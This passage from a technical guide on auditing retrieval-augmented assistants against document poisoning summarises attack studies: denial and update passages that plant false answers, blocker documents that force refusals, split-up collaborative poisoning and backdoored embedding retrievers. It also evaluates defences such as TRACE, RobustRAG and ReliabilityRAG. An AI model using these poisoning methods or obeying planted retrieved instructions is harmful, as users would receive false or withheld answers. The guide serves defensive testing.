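Duplication may explain much of this effect, because the second database was a copy of the first. If a genuine passage ranks first and a planted one second, a copy of the genuine passage pushes the planted one to third. Removing duplicates would move it back to second. Most companies' databases hold different material, so the effect may differ in size there.

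For a system with several databases, the log should record which database each chunk came from and whether k applies to each database or to the merged list. If k is 5 and applies to each of two databases, ten chunks reach the prompt. If one of the databases is small and has little genuine material on the subject, its five chunks may include planted text that would not have ranked in the top five of a merged list.

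### Retrieval depth

If k only sets where to cut a fixed ranking, exposure can't fall as k grows. The top five chunks include the top two, so a query exposed at k = 2 is still exposed at k = 5. An auditor who has saved the top 100 chunks for each query can calculate exposure for any k up to 100 without rerunning the queries.

A larger k can raise or lower the planted share of the context. One planted chunk in first place makes up half of the context at k = 2 and a fifth at k = 5. If planted chunks hold places three to five, their share rises from zero to 60%. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) points out that when an attacker has only five planted documents and all of them are already in the top five, a larger k can add only genuine ones. Whether this dilution protects the answer depends on the language model. Zhurekbay and colleagues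 found that their single passage stayed influential among added clean ones.

The average rank of retrieved planted documents is misleading when k changes. Suppose the planted documents for four questions rank 1, 1, 4 and 5. At k = 2, only the first two are retrieved, and their average rank is 1. At k = 5, all four are retrieved, and the average is 2.75. The higher average makes the planted documents seem less competitive, although the ranking is the same and twice as many questions are exposed. Pereira and colleagues define rank among the retrieved passages, so the coefficient of +0.816 for k = 5 may partly reflect this effect.

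In some systems, changing k also changes the ranking. The software may fetch twice as many candidates as it returns, so raising k lengthens the lists that it merges or reranks. As the example with lists of 20 and 100 shows, this can change the order, and a planted chunk may drop out of the results at a larger k. The auditor can run some queries at both values of k and check whether the shorter result matches the start of the longer one.

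### Comparing one setting before and after a change

Suppose an operator wants to know whether adding a reranker reduces exposure. The auditor runs the same 300 independent queries against the same index and the same planted documents, first without the reranker and then with it, keeping k at 5. Invented results might look like this:

| | Exposed with reranker | Not exposed with reranker | Total |
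|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed without reranker | 90 | 36 | 126 |
| Not exposed without reranker | 9 | 165 | 174 |
| Total | 99 | 201 | 300 |

Exposure falls from 42% to 33%, a difference of nine percentage points. Only the queries that changed provide evidence about the reranker. Let b be the number that stopped being exposed, c the number that became exposed, and n the number of queries. The difference is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is:

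√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(45 − 27²/300) / 300 = 0.022

The 95% interval for the reduction is about 4.7 to 13.3 points. If each condition used a separate set of 300 queries, the same exposure rates would give an interval of 1.3 to 16.7 points, almost twice as wide. If only a few queries change, an exact binomial test on b and c is more reliable than this formula.

The auditor should examine the nine newly exposed queries before anyone approves the change. The auditor may find from the log that the reranker ranks a planted page with a direct answer above a long policy document, which the operator could fix by rewriting the policy document. The auditor should also count the queries with a gold document in the top five before and after the change, because a setting can reduce exposure by removing genuine evidence along with the planted text.

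Changing the chunk size takes more work because the operator has to split every document again, including the genuine ones, and rebuild the index. Chunk identifiers from the two runs won't match, so the auditor compares source documents and markers instead. If the operator plans to change the chunk size and add a reranker together, the auditor should test each change alone and then both at once, because their combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

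## Testing whether a retrieved document changes the answer

When the retriever returns a planted document, the language model may follow it or answer from the genuine passages beside it. Exposure therefore sets only an upper limit on the share of answers that planted text can change. The auditor measures the actual change by comparing the assistant's answers with and without the planted document.

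### Three runs for each question

The auditor puts every question to the assistant three times, with the same language model, prompt and settings:

1. Clean run: the index contains no planted documents.
2. Natural run: the index contains the planted documents, and the model receives whatever the retriever returns.
3. Forced run: the auditor puts the planted document into the context in place of the lowest-ranked chunk, whether or not the retriever would have returned it.

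Suppose the auditor has 250 questions and the assistant answers 200 of them correctly in the clean run. In the natural run, the retriever returns the planted document for 80 of those 200 (40%), and the assistant gives the planted answer for 40 of the 80 (50%). The overall effect is 0.40 × 0.50, or 20%. If the assistant still gets the other 50 questions wrong, counting every wrong answer in the natural run would give 90 out of 250, or 36%, even though the assistant also got 50 of those 90 wrong in the clean run.

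The forced run estimates what would happen if someone improved the planted document until it always reached the context. Suppose it changes 70 of the 200 answers (35%): the 40 that also changed in the natural run, plus 30 of the 120 for which the retriever had not returned the document. Multiplying this 35% by the 40% retrieval rate gives 14%, but the natural run changed 20% of the answers. The product is too low because the planted document is more likely both to be retrieved and to change the answer when the genuine evidence is weak. The product is only correct if both rates come from the natural run.

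Forcing a document in also removes a genuine chunk, which can change the answer by itself. The auditor can measure how often this happens with a fourth run that puts an unrelated company document in the same place. The auditor should also repeat the clean run, because many models vary their answers between runs. If 3% of answers change between two clean runs, and 3% also change when a document is planted, the planted document has no measurable effect.

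### Four outcomes and their scores

A planted document can make the assistant give a chosen false answer, refuse to answer, slant a summary or follow an instruction it contains. A single success rate would mix these effects together, so each needs its own test and score. The tests below use invented subjects so that nobody acts on a false statement. For the first two tests, the auditor adds a reference document to the clean index. This document states that the bicycle scheme at the fictional Tarnwell depot opens at 7.40.

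| Outcome | Planted document | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen false answer | Gives the opening time as 8.15 | Share of questions answered with 7.40 in the clean run and 8.15 afterwards |
| Refusal | Describes the opening time as unconfirmed | Share of questions answered in the clean run and refused afterwards |
| Biased summary | Praises an invented canteen that the other test reviews both praise and criticise | Change in the balance between favourable and unfavourable points |
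| Obedience | Asks for the sum of 412 and 365 at the end of the answer | Share of answers that contain 777 |

Searching answers for the planted text is quick but unreliable. The reply "It opens at 7.40, although one page gives 8.15" contains the false time, 8.15, but gives 7.40 as correct. A person, or a second language model whose judgements a person has checked, should decide which time the answer gives as correct. The instruction test avoids this problem because the number 777 doesn't appear in the document, so the assistant can't produce it by quoting.

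Before testing a summary, the auditor lists the main points in the genuine reviews. The balance is the share of favourable points that the summary mentions minus the share of unfavourable ones. A clean summary that mentions three of four favourable points and three of four unfavourable ones has a balance of 0. If the later summary mentions all four favourable points and one unfavourable one, its balance is 0.75. Summaries vary a lot between attempts, so this test needs several runs per condition and a rater who doesn't know which condition produced each summary.

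### One planted document

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested their single-passage attack on 100 questions from each of three public collections, keeping only questions that the system had answered correctly without the attack. Contriever retrieved five passages per question. The attack passage states a false answer, names the correct one, and explains why earlier sources supposedly got the answer wrong. They compared it with other one-document attacks, including a version of *PoisonedRAG* that only asserts the false answer, one that presents it as a recent update, and a direct, instruction-style injection. The table gives the share of Natural Questions answers that contained the false answer.

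| Language model | Assertion | Denial of the correct answer | Update | Instruction-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 68% | 89% | 77% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 55% | 44% | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 69% | 82% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 44% | 76% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49% | 60% | 60% | 34% |

With 100 questions, each figure has a margin of error of up to about ten points either way, but the largest differences are much larger than that. An auditor who tested GPT-5.5 only with denials would have reported 44% and missed the 76% for updates, so testing several wordings is as important as testing many questions.

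The study doesn't report how often the retriever returned the planted passage, but the table gives a rough minimum. Mistral-7B gave the false answer for 89% of the questions, so the retriever probably returned the passage for at least about that many. If the other models received the same passages, GPT-5.5 followed a retrieved denial in 44% to 49% of cases (0.44/0.89 = 0.49), so most of the gap between the two comes from the language model. The forced runs support this. When the passage was forced into a context of five, Mistral-7B gave the false answer 89% of the time in one trial and 93% to 95% in another, close to its rate with ordinary retrieval. The rate was still 93% with 19 clean passages beside the planted one.

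Removing the denial from the passage lowered the average success rate on Natural Questions from 79.0% to 58.5% across four models. Across all three collections, the full passage succeeded 83.5% of the time with the four cheaper models and 53.2% with the four stronger ones. The update attack's success rate fell much less, from 76.5% to 64.7%. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a strong model can check a denial against what it learned in training but can't easily rule out that a fact has changed since then.

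If that is right, these figures may understate the risk for a company's own documents. A model's training data may include the number of episodes in a television series, but it won't include the meal allowance. The Tarnwell questions are a fairer test for internal policies because their answers aren't in the training data either.

The scoring may also overstate some results. Zhurekbay and colleagues counted a reply as a success if it contained the false answer. In their example, the correct answer is 23 and the false answer is 24, so a reply that mentions 24 in order to reject it would count as a success, and so would one that mentions the year 2024.

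### Influence spread over several documents

An attacker can also split a false claim across several documents that each look harmless alone. In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) planted five such documents per question. They targeted 120 words per document, with roughly 19 to 29 of those words supporting the false answer. One document might present the claim as background knowledge, while another might blur the difference between the true and false answers.

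The study covered 108 configurations, using 100 pairs of questions from HotpotQA and MS MARCO. Planting the documents in two databases instead of one raised the attack's success rate by 11.0 percentage points on average, and raising the retrieval depth k from 2 to 5 added 7.6 points. Adding a second database lowered the success rate by 8.4 points. In the same group's earlier study of more direct planted passages, retrieval depth was not among the five strongest influences on success, which fits the idea that weak documents need to be retrieved together.

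But the experiment doesn't establish that the documents have a cumulative effect. One of the five supports the false answer more openly than the rest and could account for most of the effect. A larger k would also make that document more likely to reach the context. The auditor can check by forcing each document into the context alone, then all five together, and counting the questions whose answer changes only with the full set. A context of ten passages works better than five for this test, because five planted documents would fill the smaller context and leave no room for genuine evidence.

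Pereira and colleagues also found the documents harder to detect than directly poisoned ones, using a score they designed. The score gives 45 points out of 100 to any sentence that contains the false answer, so an attack that avoids stating the answer was bound to score lower. The result shows that a check for explicit false claims would miss many of these documents, but other kinds of screening might catch them.

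### Differences between language models

Two models can respond very differently to the same retrieved passages. In Pereira and colleagues' earlier study of 432 configurations, the attack's success rate at producing false answers was 16.9 percentage points higher with gpt-oss-120b than with llama-4-scout. The refusal rate was 8.0 points lower and the rate of correct answers was 8.8 points lower. Together, these decreases nearly equal the increase in false answers, so in net terms about half of the extra false answers replaced refusals and about half replaced correct answers.

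With the five weaker documents, the same comparison gave 8.8 points more false answers, 6.4 points fewer refusals and 2.4 points fewer correct answers. The drop in refusals accounted for most of the rise in false answers. A company that chose a model only for its low rate of false answers might get one that often refuses, so the audit should report all three rates and the refusal rate in the clean run. Neither study describes excluding questions that the models got wrong without planted text, so the absolute rates could include some ordinary errors.

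The prompt also affects the result. When Zhurekbay and colleagues added instructions to treat retrieved text sceptically, the denial attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 69% to 19% with GPT-5.2, but only from 89% to 86% with Mistral-7B. The auditor should test the production model with the production prompt and repeat the test when either changes.

### Documents that cause refusals

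*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024), the main early study of refusals, showed that one "blocker" document could stop a system from answering a particular question, even when most of the retrieved passages were genuine. The owner of a badly reviewed business, for example, might want to keep an assistant from summarising the reviews. The attacker had to know the exact question and query the system repeatedly while editing the document, but didn't need to know which embedding or language model the system used. Repeating the question in the document got it retrieved more than 97% of the time.

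The models in that study are now old, so its success rates are a poor guide to current systems, but its classification of refusals is still useful for scoring. The assistant may claim that it lacks information, that an answer would be harmful, or that an answer would be false or misleading. A script that searches only for "I don't know" would miss the last two. A good safety score can't replace this test, because Shafran and colleagues found that models with higher scores on standard safety tests tended to be easier to block. This is partly because the attack exploits a model's readiness to refuse unsafe requests.

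Refusals are harder to notice in production than false answers. An employee who reads that the allowance is 90 euros can check the policy, but one who reads that the documents don't state the allowance will probably ask a colleague. The operator can look for questions that the assistant used to answer and now refuses, and compare the passages retrieved before and after the change.

### Tracing a bad answer to its source

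When someone reports a bad answer, the auditor can look for its source by removing retrieved passages one at a time. The auditor first rebuilds the exact prompt from the log and runs it several times to confirm that the bad answer returns. The auditor then removes one passage, keeps the others in the same order, and runs the prompt again without letting the system fetch a replacement. Testing each passage this way takes five runs for a prompt with five passages, or more if the answers vary.

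If removing one passage brings back the correct answer, that passage was necessary for the error. But if two planted pages both give 90 euros, the assistant may repeat the figure when only one is removed. The auditor should also give the model each passage alone, which would show that either page can cause the error by itself. If several weak passages affect the answer only in combination, these two tests may not be enough. Five passages have only 32 combinations, so the auditor can try them all, but ten have 1,024, so it makes more sense to start by removing groups of passages from the same source.

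*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, published in June 2026, describes a faster method called TRACE, which looks for words with an unusually strong influence on the model. TRACE calculates how strongly a small change to each token's internal representation would affect the probability that the model writes "Yes, the answer is:". It ignores punctuation, very common words and words from the question. It then looks for influential phrases that recur across the retrieved documents, and repeats the calculation with each phrase in place of "Yes, the answer is:". If influential words still recur across enough documents, it raises an alert.

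With balanced settings, TRACE detected 88.1% of the poisoned sets and raised false alarms on 13.2% of the clean ones, averaged over three small open models and three question collections. The words it identified included part of the attacker's chosen answer for 81.0% of the poisoned sets. TRACE took a little over a second per question with Llama-3.1-8B, while a method that questions a language model about the documents took about nine seconds.

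These results apply to attacks that plant five documents with the same false answer. The balanced settings require a phrase to recur in at least four documents, so three planted documents would usually go undetected. TRACE is not validated for attacks that plant a single document, such as the denial passage, and removing passages works best in those cases. TRACE also needs access to the model's internal calculations, so it can't run directly on a model that a company can access only through a commercial interface.

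TRACE also raises false alarms when clean documents agree with each other. In 17 clean sets chosen because at least three passages supported the correct answer, the false alarm rate rose to 39.2%. If 1% of 10,000 questions retrieved poisoned sets, TRACE would raise about 88 correct alerts and 1,303 false ones. TRACE is more useful after a complaint, when it is already much more likely that something is wrong.

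### Proving a limit on the effect

All these tests cover only the documents the auditor thought to write. A proof can cover every possible text, but only by assuming a limit on how many of the retrieved passages the attacker controls.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a defence that allows such proofs. It divides the retrieved passages into groups, asks the model the question separately for each group, and combines the answers. A planted passage can then affect only the answer from its own group.

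The simplest case is a vote between fixed answers, with one passage in each group. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages and an attacker can plant one. The planted passage pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine one, leaving nine. If six of the nine give 45 euros and three give 30, the margin is three votes, so one extra vote can't change the winner, whatever the planted passage contains. If the attacker can plant three passages, seven genuine ones remain. If five of those give 45 and two give 30, the margin is again three, but three extra votes for 30 could produce a tie. The guarantee requires a margin larger than the number of planted passages, so the answer isn't guaranteed in this second case.

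Free-text answers are harder to count because "45 euros" and "the allowance is 45 euros a day" mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each separate answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and asks the model to write a final answer from the frequent keywords. A planted passage can add only one to any count, so the number of possible keyword lists is finite and the auditor can generate an answer from each. If all these answers are correct, the final answer will be correct for any planted text within the limit.

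On RealtimeQA, a collection of questions about news, Xiang and colleagues report that their defended system has 71% accuracy without an attack and a guaranteed accuracy of at least 38% under attack. The undefended system has 69% accuracy without an attack and no guarantee. Their evaluation mostly allows one corrupted passage in ten. The defended system answers another 33% of the questions correctly without a proof that it would still do so under attack, but this doesn't mean that an attack on them would succeed. The calculation requires the correct answer and the genuine passages, so it can certify questions in a test set but not a new question from an employee.

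*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps more of the retrieved text. It also has the language model answer the question separately from each passage, then uses a second model to check every pair of answers for contradictions. It selects the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, preferring higher-ranked passages in a tie, and gives that group to the language model. With ten passages, this takes 45 comparisons, and the language model is called 11 times instead of once.

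Their proof allows up to a fifth of the passages to be corrupted, but it assumes that the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes. With two corrupted passages out of ten, the checker would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in 16 pairs of genuine answers as contradictory. The checker they chose is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those figures measure something slightly different from the rate of false contradictions, and they don't establish that the condition holds. The proof also shows only that the chance of excluding every corrupted passage approaches 100% as the number of passages grows, so it gives no guarantee for ten.

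### What the defences cost

Shen and colleagues compared both defences with an undefended system, planting an instruction in either the first or the last of ten passages. The results below are for GPT-4o-mini, with accuracy in percent for the first two tasks and a quality score out of 100 for the biographies.

| Task | System | No attack | First passage planted | Last passage planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
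| RealtimeQA | Undefended | 77 | 49 | 64 |
| RealtimeQA | RobustRAG | 71 | 68 | 70 |
| RealtimeQA | ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 |
| Natural Questions | Undefended | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
| Natural Questions | RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Natural Questions | ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 |
| Biographies | Undefended | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| Biographies | RobustRAG | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
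| Biographies | ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

RobustRAG lowered scores by about six points on the questions and 20 on the biographies, where reducing long answers to keywords loses a lot of detail. ReliabilityRAG lowered them by at most one point. ReliabilityRAG did worse when the planted passage ranked first, because it treats a high rank as a sign of reliability. Shen and colleagues justify this on the grounds that search engine companies work to resist manipulation. A company's own index may have no such protection, and the retrieval tests described earlier show how easily a planted document can rank first there.

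Zhurekbay and colleagues independently tested RobustRAG with a single planted document. On Natural Questions with Mistral-7B, it lowered the denial attack's success rate from 89% to 17%. On HotpotQA, the rate with the defence was still 37%. The other four attacks had similar rates, between 34% and 39%, although their rates without the defence ranged from 57% to 86%. This similarity suggests that many of the responses contained the false answer for some reason other than the attack. Running the defence without the planted document would settle this, and an auditor who tests a defence should always include such a run.

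Once the number of corrupted passages exceeds the limit, the proofs no longer apply, though the defences may still help. Shen and colleagues tested a version of their system that samples small groups of passages, planting text in up to 20 of 50 passages. Its accuracy declined gradually, while RobustRAG's fell much faster. The planted passages were always the lowest-ranked ones, which favours a system that relies on rank. When most passages are planted, selecting the largest consistent group can increase the harm by discarding the genuine ones. If six planted passages give 90 euros and four genuine ones give 45, the language model receives only the false figure.

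An operator who relies on such a defence needs to know how often planted passages would exceed its limit. The auditor can find out from the natural run by counting the planted chunks in the top-k for each question. The auditor has to count chunks rather than documents because one long document can fill several places. If the defence is certified for one corrupted passage in ten and a single uploaded file puts three chunks into the top ten, the certificate doesn't cover that question.

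## Testing whether the embedding model preserves meaning

An embedding model can work as designed and still cause the retriever to rank the wrong document first. Suppose one chunk reads "Use form TR-114 for trips that require a visa" and another reads "Use form TR-120 for trips that do not require a visa." An employee asks which form to use for a trip that doesn't require a visa, and the retriever ranks the TR-114 chunk first. Nobody has planted a document or altered a vector. If an auditor embedded both chunks again to check for tampering, the new vectors would match the stored ones apart from small numerical differences, and the auditor would find nothing wrong.

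An embedding model can give two sentences with different meanings almost the same vector because they share a subject and most of their words. To find such failures, the auditor has to test whether the model separates texts whose differences matter to users.

### Writing the test pairs

Each test has a query, a document that answers it and a similar document that doesn't.

| What the test covers | Query | Right document | Wrong document |
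|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Managers must approve hotels before travel." | "Hotel bookings need a manager's consent in advance." | "Managers must approve hotels after travel." |
| Negation | "Which form is for trips that don't require a visa?" | The TR-120 chunk | The TR-114 chunk |
| Number | "What can I claim for meals on a 12-hour trip?" | "Meals on a 12-hour trip: 30 euros." | "Meals on a 21-hour trip: 45 euros." |
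| Swapped names | "How much does Tarnwell pay Oakby for storage?" | "Tarnwell pays Oakby 400 euros for storage." | "Oakby pays Tarnwell 250 euros for storage." |
| Domain term | "What is the per diem in Lisbon?" | "The daily subsistence rate in Lisbon is 60 euros." | "The daily parking rate in Lisbon is 20 euros." |
| Other language | The meal question in German | The English meal policy | A German page about office supplies |

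A test query must contain the detail that distinguishes the right document from the others. "How much can I spend on food?" fits a chunk that gives the limit as 45 euros as well as one that gives it as 90, so no embedding model could pass that test. The auditor also shouldn't expect the model to rank the correct figure higher because it is true. *Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, 2025) compared 12 embedding models with the language models they were built from and concluded that training for retrieval had reduced their factual knowledge.

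The auditor should take the domain terms from the company's own abbreviations and product names, which a public model is least likely to have learned. In the language test, the wrong document is in the same language as the query. If that document ranks first, the model is weighting language more heavily than subject.

### Scoring by rank

Meeting a fixed similarity threshold, such as "related texts must score at least 0.8", is weak evidence that the model can separate two documents. *Symphonym* (2026) describes a model for matching place names across scripts. In the model's first version, 83.7% of genuine spelling variants passed a threshold of 0.7, but so did 70.5% of names with their letters scrambled. A more informative test is whether each genuine variant ranks higher than a scramble of the same name, which it did in 95.0% of cases after retraining.

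For the two visa forms, invented cosine scores might look like this:

| Query | TR-114 chunk (visa) | TR-120 chunk (no visa) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip that requires a visa | 0.86 | 0.84 | Right |
| Trip that doesn't require a visa | 0.85 | 0.83 | Wrong |

All four scores pass a threshold of 0.80. Raising the threshold to 0.845 fixes the first query but makes the second worse, because it removes the right document and keeps the wrong one.

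If the model ranks the same chunk first for both queries, counting each query separately gives it a score of 50%, which makes it look partly competent. Pairwise accuracy counts a pair as correct only if the model ranks the right chunk first for both queries. A model that ignores the negation would score close to 0% on this measure, and random ranking would score 25% (½ × ½). For tests with only one query, such as the paraphrase test, random ranking would score 50%.

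If 48 of 200 independent pairs pass, the pairwise accuracy is 24% (95% Wilson interval 19% to 30%), which is no better than chance.

The auditor should also add both documents to the full staging index and check which reach the top-k. As with planted text, the failure is more serious if only the wrong document does.

### Negation

*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023), the standard test of negation in retrieval, is built from 2,556 pairs of paragraphs. In one pair, the first paragraph says that cheaper steel replaced nickel in coins "except in the United States and Canada", and the second says that it replaced nickel there too. For each paragraph, crowd workers wrote a question that only that paragraph could answer. The questions could not include words found in only one of the two paragraphs, so that matching words wouldn't reveal the right one.

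People found the task trivial, but no model that represents each text by a single vector got more than 12% of the pairs right. Most did worse than chance because they ranked the same paragraph first for both questions.

van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test with newer models:

| Model | Type | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | – | 25% |
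| all-mpnet-base-v2 | Embedding | 8.1% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Embedding | 16.2% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Embedding | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B | Embedding | 39.0% |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | Reranker | 43.5% |
| jina-reranker-v2-base-multilingual | Reranker | 65.2% |
| o3-mini, prompted to rank | Language model | 77.3% |

Rerankers generally did better than embedding models, so adding one can correct many negation errors, provided that the right document is on the shortlist.

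Training an embedding model on negation also helps, but it can damage ordinary search. One model rose from 11.1% to about 50% on NevIR after such training, but its mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO fell to 0.06. (This measure averages 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result, so 1 is perfect.) Stopping training at a point that balanced both tests gave 48.9% on NevIR and 0.20 on MS MARCO. The improvement didn't carry over to questions that exclude something, such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?" An audit should therefore test both negations in documents and exclusions in queries.

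In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reverse one claim in each of about 63,000 documents, then compared the scores of the original and edited versions. When the edit changed less than 2% of the text, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the original higher in 58% of pairs, a recent Jina model in 56%, and BM25 in 84%. Qwen3's scores for the two versions typically differed by only about 0.01, so it barely distinguished them.

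Abrishamchian and colleagues conclude that BM25 separates the versions much better. But their queries are general topics that don't favour either version, so ranking the original higher isn't the same as finding the right answer. BM25 could rank it higher just because adding "not" makes a document slightly longer. On NevIR, where the question determines which document is right, simple word matching got only 2% of pairs right, although the rule against distinctive words made a low score likely.

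*Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, 2026) reports a stronger result for BM25 in a biomedical system. When searching for evidence that contradicted a claim, dense search had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.023, and a design based on BM25 did far better. This was one system in one field, so a company considering giving BM25 more weight should first run the pair tests on its own documents.

### Numbers and other small edits

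Embedding models also handle numbers poorly. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, wrote 1,000 financial questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differ only in a number. For this question, an investor owns 20% in the right answer and 5% in the wrong one. Thirteen models chose the right answer 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% expected by chance.

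Accuracy varied widely with the format of the numbers. NV-Embed-v2 reached 74.2% with numbers such as 0.8, while the average for four-digit whole numbers was exactly 50%. An auditor should therefore test numbers in the formats the company's documents use, including percentages and numbers with commas. The auditor should also include questions that only require matching the same words, such as "12-hour trip" in both the question and a policy, because these are easier than questions that require the model to compare two quantities.

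Swapped roles cause fewer errors than negation, at least in small models. Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, took a sentence s and a paraphrase p, then generated an altered sentence f that looked similar to s but meant something else. For the similarity function E, a model passes if:

E(s, p) > E(s, f)

An embedding model that preserves meaning should place "The snake bites the tiger" closer to "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent" than to "The tiger bites the snake". Across 29 mostly small and older models, the altered sentence was at least as close to the original as the paraphrase was in 31% of cases with an antonym, 29% with a negation and 21% with swapped roles. The models' rankings on these tests agreed only moderately with their rankings on MTEB, a widely used set of embedding benchmarks (the rank correlation was 0.54), so a high MTEB ranking is weak evidence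 that a model will pass these tests.

*SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025) applied a stricter test to five commercial models. Each model had to place a version with typos or synonyms closest to the original document, a summary next, and a version with a changed meaning furthest away. The full order was correct in 31.9% of cases for gemini-embedding-001 and 1.1% for text-embedding-3-small. These scores probably overstate the problem for retrieval. A long document with one negated sentence still has almost the same content as the original, so it is reasonable for its vector to be closer than that of a short summary. Short chunks are a fairer test because the changed sentence makes up more of the text.

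### Invisible and look-alike characters

For character tests, the auditor compares three versions of a chunk: the clean text, a version with invisible or look-alike characters, and that second version after the company's normal cleaning. All three should rank in nearly the same place for the chunk's test query. If only the second version ranks lower, the cleaning works and needs to run before the embedding step. If the third version also ranks lower, the cleaning is leaving some of those characters in.

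*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) shows how effective cleaning can be, although it tested detectors of AI-written text instead of retrievers. Removing zero-width characters restored 97% of documents exactly. For look-alike letters, a table of 47 replacements corrected 61.8% of the substituted characters. Unicode's full list corrected 98.0%, but it also raised false alarms on clean human text for four of the nine detectors. The auditor should therefore run the cleaning on ordinary documents too, especially those with Greek or Cyrillic names, and check that their rankings don't change.

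Extra spaces in a text can change its embedding, depending on the model. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) explains that some models, including BGE-large, discard extra spaces before processing the text, while others produce a different vector. The result of a spacing test on one model therefore may not hold for another.

### Vectors from two models in one index

Vectors from different models aren't comparable, even when they have the same number of dimensions. Training determines how far apart a model places two texts, but not the direction in which either vector points. If every vector were rotated in the same way, the similarities between them would stay the same.

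In the earlier example, the question about food is at 0 degrees, the gold document at 20 and the outdated policy at 25. A new model might produce embeddings rotated by 70 degrees. If it re-embeds the whole corpus, the question is at 70, the gold document at 90 and the outdated policy at 95, so the ranking stays the same. But if it has embedded the question and not these two documents, they are still at 20 and 25. The gold document is then 50 degrees from the question and the outdated policy is 45 degrees away, so the outdated policy ranks higher. A chunk about parking that the new model has already embedded, 40 degrees from the question, ranks above both.

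Real models differ by more than a rotation, and real vectors have far more dimensions. If the two models' directions are unrelated, a vector from the old model will usually be almost at right angles to a query embedded with the new one. Old chunks then nearly disappear from the results, however relevant they are.

A database usually checks only a vector's length, so it can't prevent vectors from two models from being mixed if they have the same length. Google's *Gemini Embedding now generally available in the Gemini API* lists 3,072 numbers as one of three recommended lengths for gemini-embedding-001, and its successor, Gemini Embedding 2, also produces 3,072 by default. The two models are incompatible according to gaga.art's *Gemini Embedding 2*, but that is a marketing page, so an operator should confirm the claim with Google. Google's *Embeddings* says the older model is still available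 for text, so one ingestion job could keep using it after another has switched.

A mixed index usually results from partial re-indexing, which can happen when the operator re-embeds the corpus gradually or a job fails halfway. It is safer to build a complete new index alongside the old one and switch when it is ready, as *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) describes. At Google's listed price of $0.15 per million tokens, embedding a million chunks of 500 tokens costs $75, not counting the work of building the index.

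Vejendla's method keeps the old index and converts each new query's vector to match it. In text tests that switched the embedding model from MiniLM to MPNet, even a simple rotation recovered 95% to 97% of the recall of a fully re-embedded index. Without conversion, recall was 59% to 72% of that level. That result is a poor guide to a mixed index because MiniLM's vectors have 384 numbers and MPNet's have 768, so they can't be compared until something makes the lengths match.

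A fixed set of reference queries can reveal a mixed index:

1. Choose about 200 queries whose gold documents come from different sources and indexing dates.
2. On an approved index, save each query's vector and top ten results, along with the model's name, version and settings.
3. Repeat the queries after every re-index or software update, and at regular intervals in between.
4. Compare the share of gold documents in the top five, grouped by the date on which the system embedded them.

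Suppose the number of queries with the gold document in the top five falls from 180 of 200 (90%) to 112 (56%). Among the 120 queries whose gold documents the new model has embedded, the number is still 108, but among the other 80 it has fallen from 72 to 4. This pattern strongly suggests a mixed index. If the results had fallen equally regardless of when the documents were embedded, the more likely explanation would be that the query model had changed and the stored vectors had not.

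Changes in the top ten are weaker evidence, because a properly completed upgrade also changes the order of results. The saved query vectors help detect when a provider updates a model without changing its name. If the same query now gives a clearly different vector, the model or its settings have changed. A signed model identifier in each record would show directly which model produced each chunk's embedding.

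### Backdoored embedding models

A backdoored embedding model works normally until the text contains a trigger, such as a rare word. The model then gives that text a vector close to those of content the attacker has chosen. An attacker could publish such a model for others to download, or replace the model file on a company's server. Recomputing the stored vectors with the backdoored model would not reveal the backdoor, because the vectors would match.

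*Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) tested this in systems that retrieve code examples to help a language model write software. The backdoored retriever selected the attacker's code up to 15 times as often as retrievers did under ordinary poisoning methods. The language model then produced vulnerable code nearly twice as often. An attacker may also be able to alter a finished retriever, which is the subject of *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems* (2026).

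Ordinary benchmarks miss backdoors because they rarely contain the trigger. If a trigger appears in one of every 100,000 queries, a benchmark of 10,000 queries has about a 10% chance of including it. Even if it did, a single bad result would hardly change the average score.

The auditor should first compare cryptographic hashes of the model, tokeniser and configuration files with those from the publisher, because changing any of these files can change the vectors. A match shows that nobody has altered the files since the publisher released them, but not that the publisher trained the model honestly. A customer who can use the model only through a commercial interface has no files to check.

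The auditor can also run the same queries through a second embedding model and list the chunks that rank in the top five with one model and below 100 with the other. Even models that haven't been tampered with will rank many chunks differently, so the auditor should look for listed chunks that share an unusual word or a source. The second model should have a different base model and different training data, because two models fine-tuned from the same backdoored model may share the backdoor.

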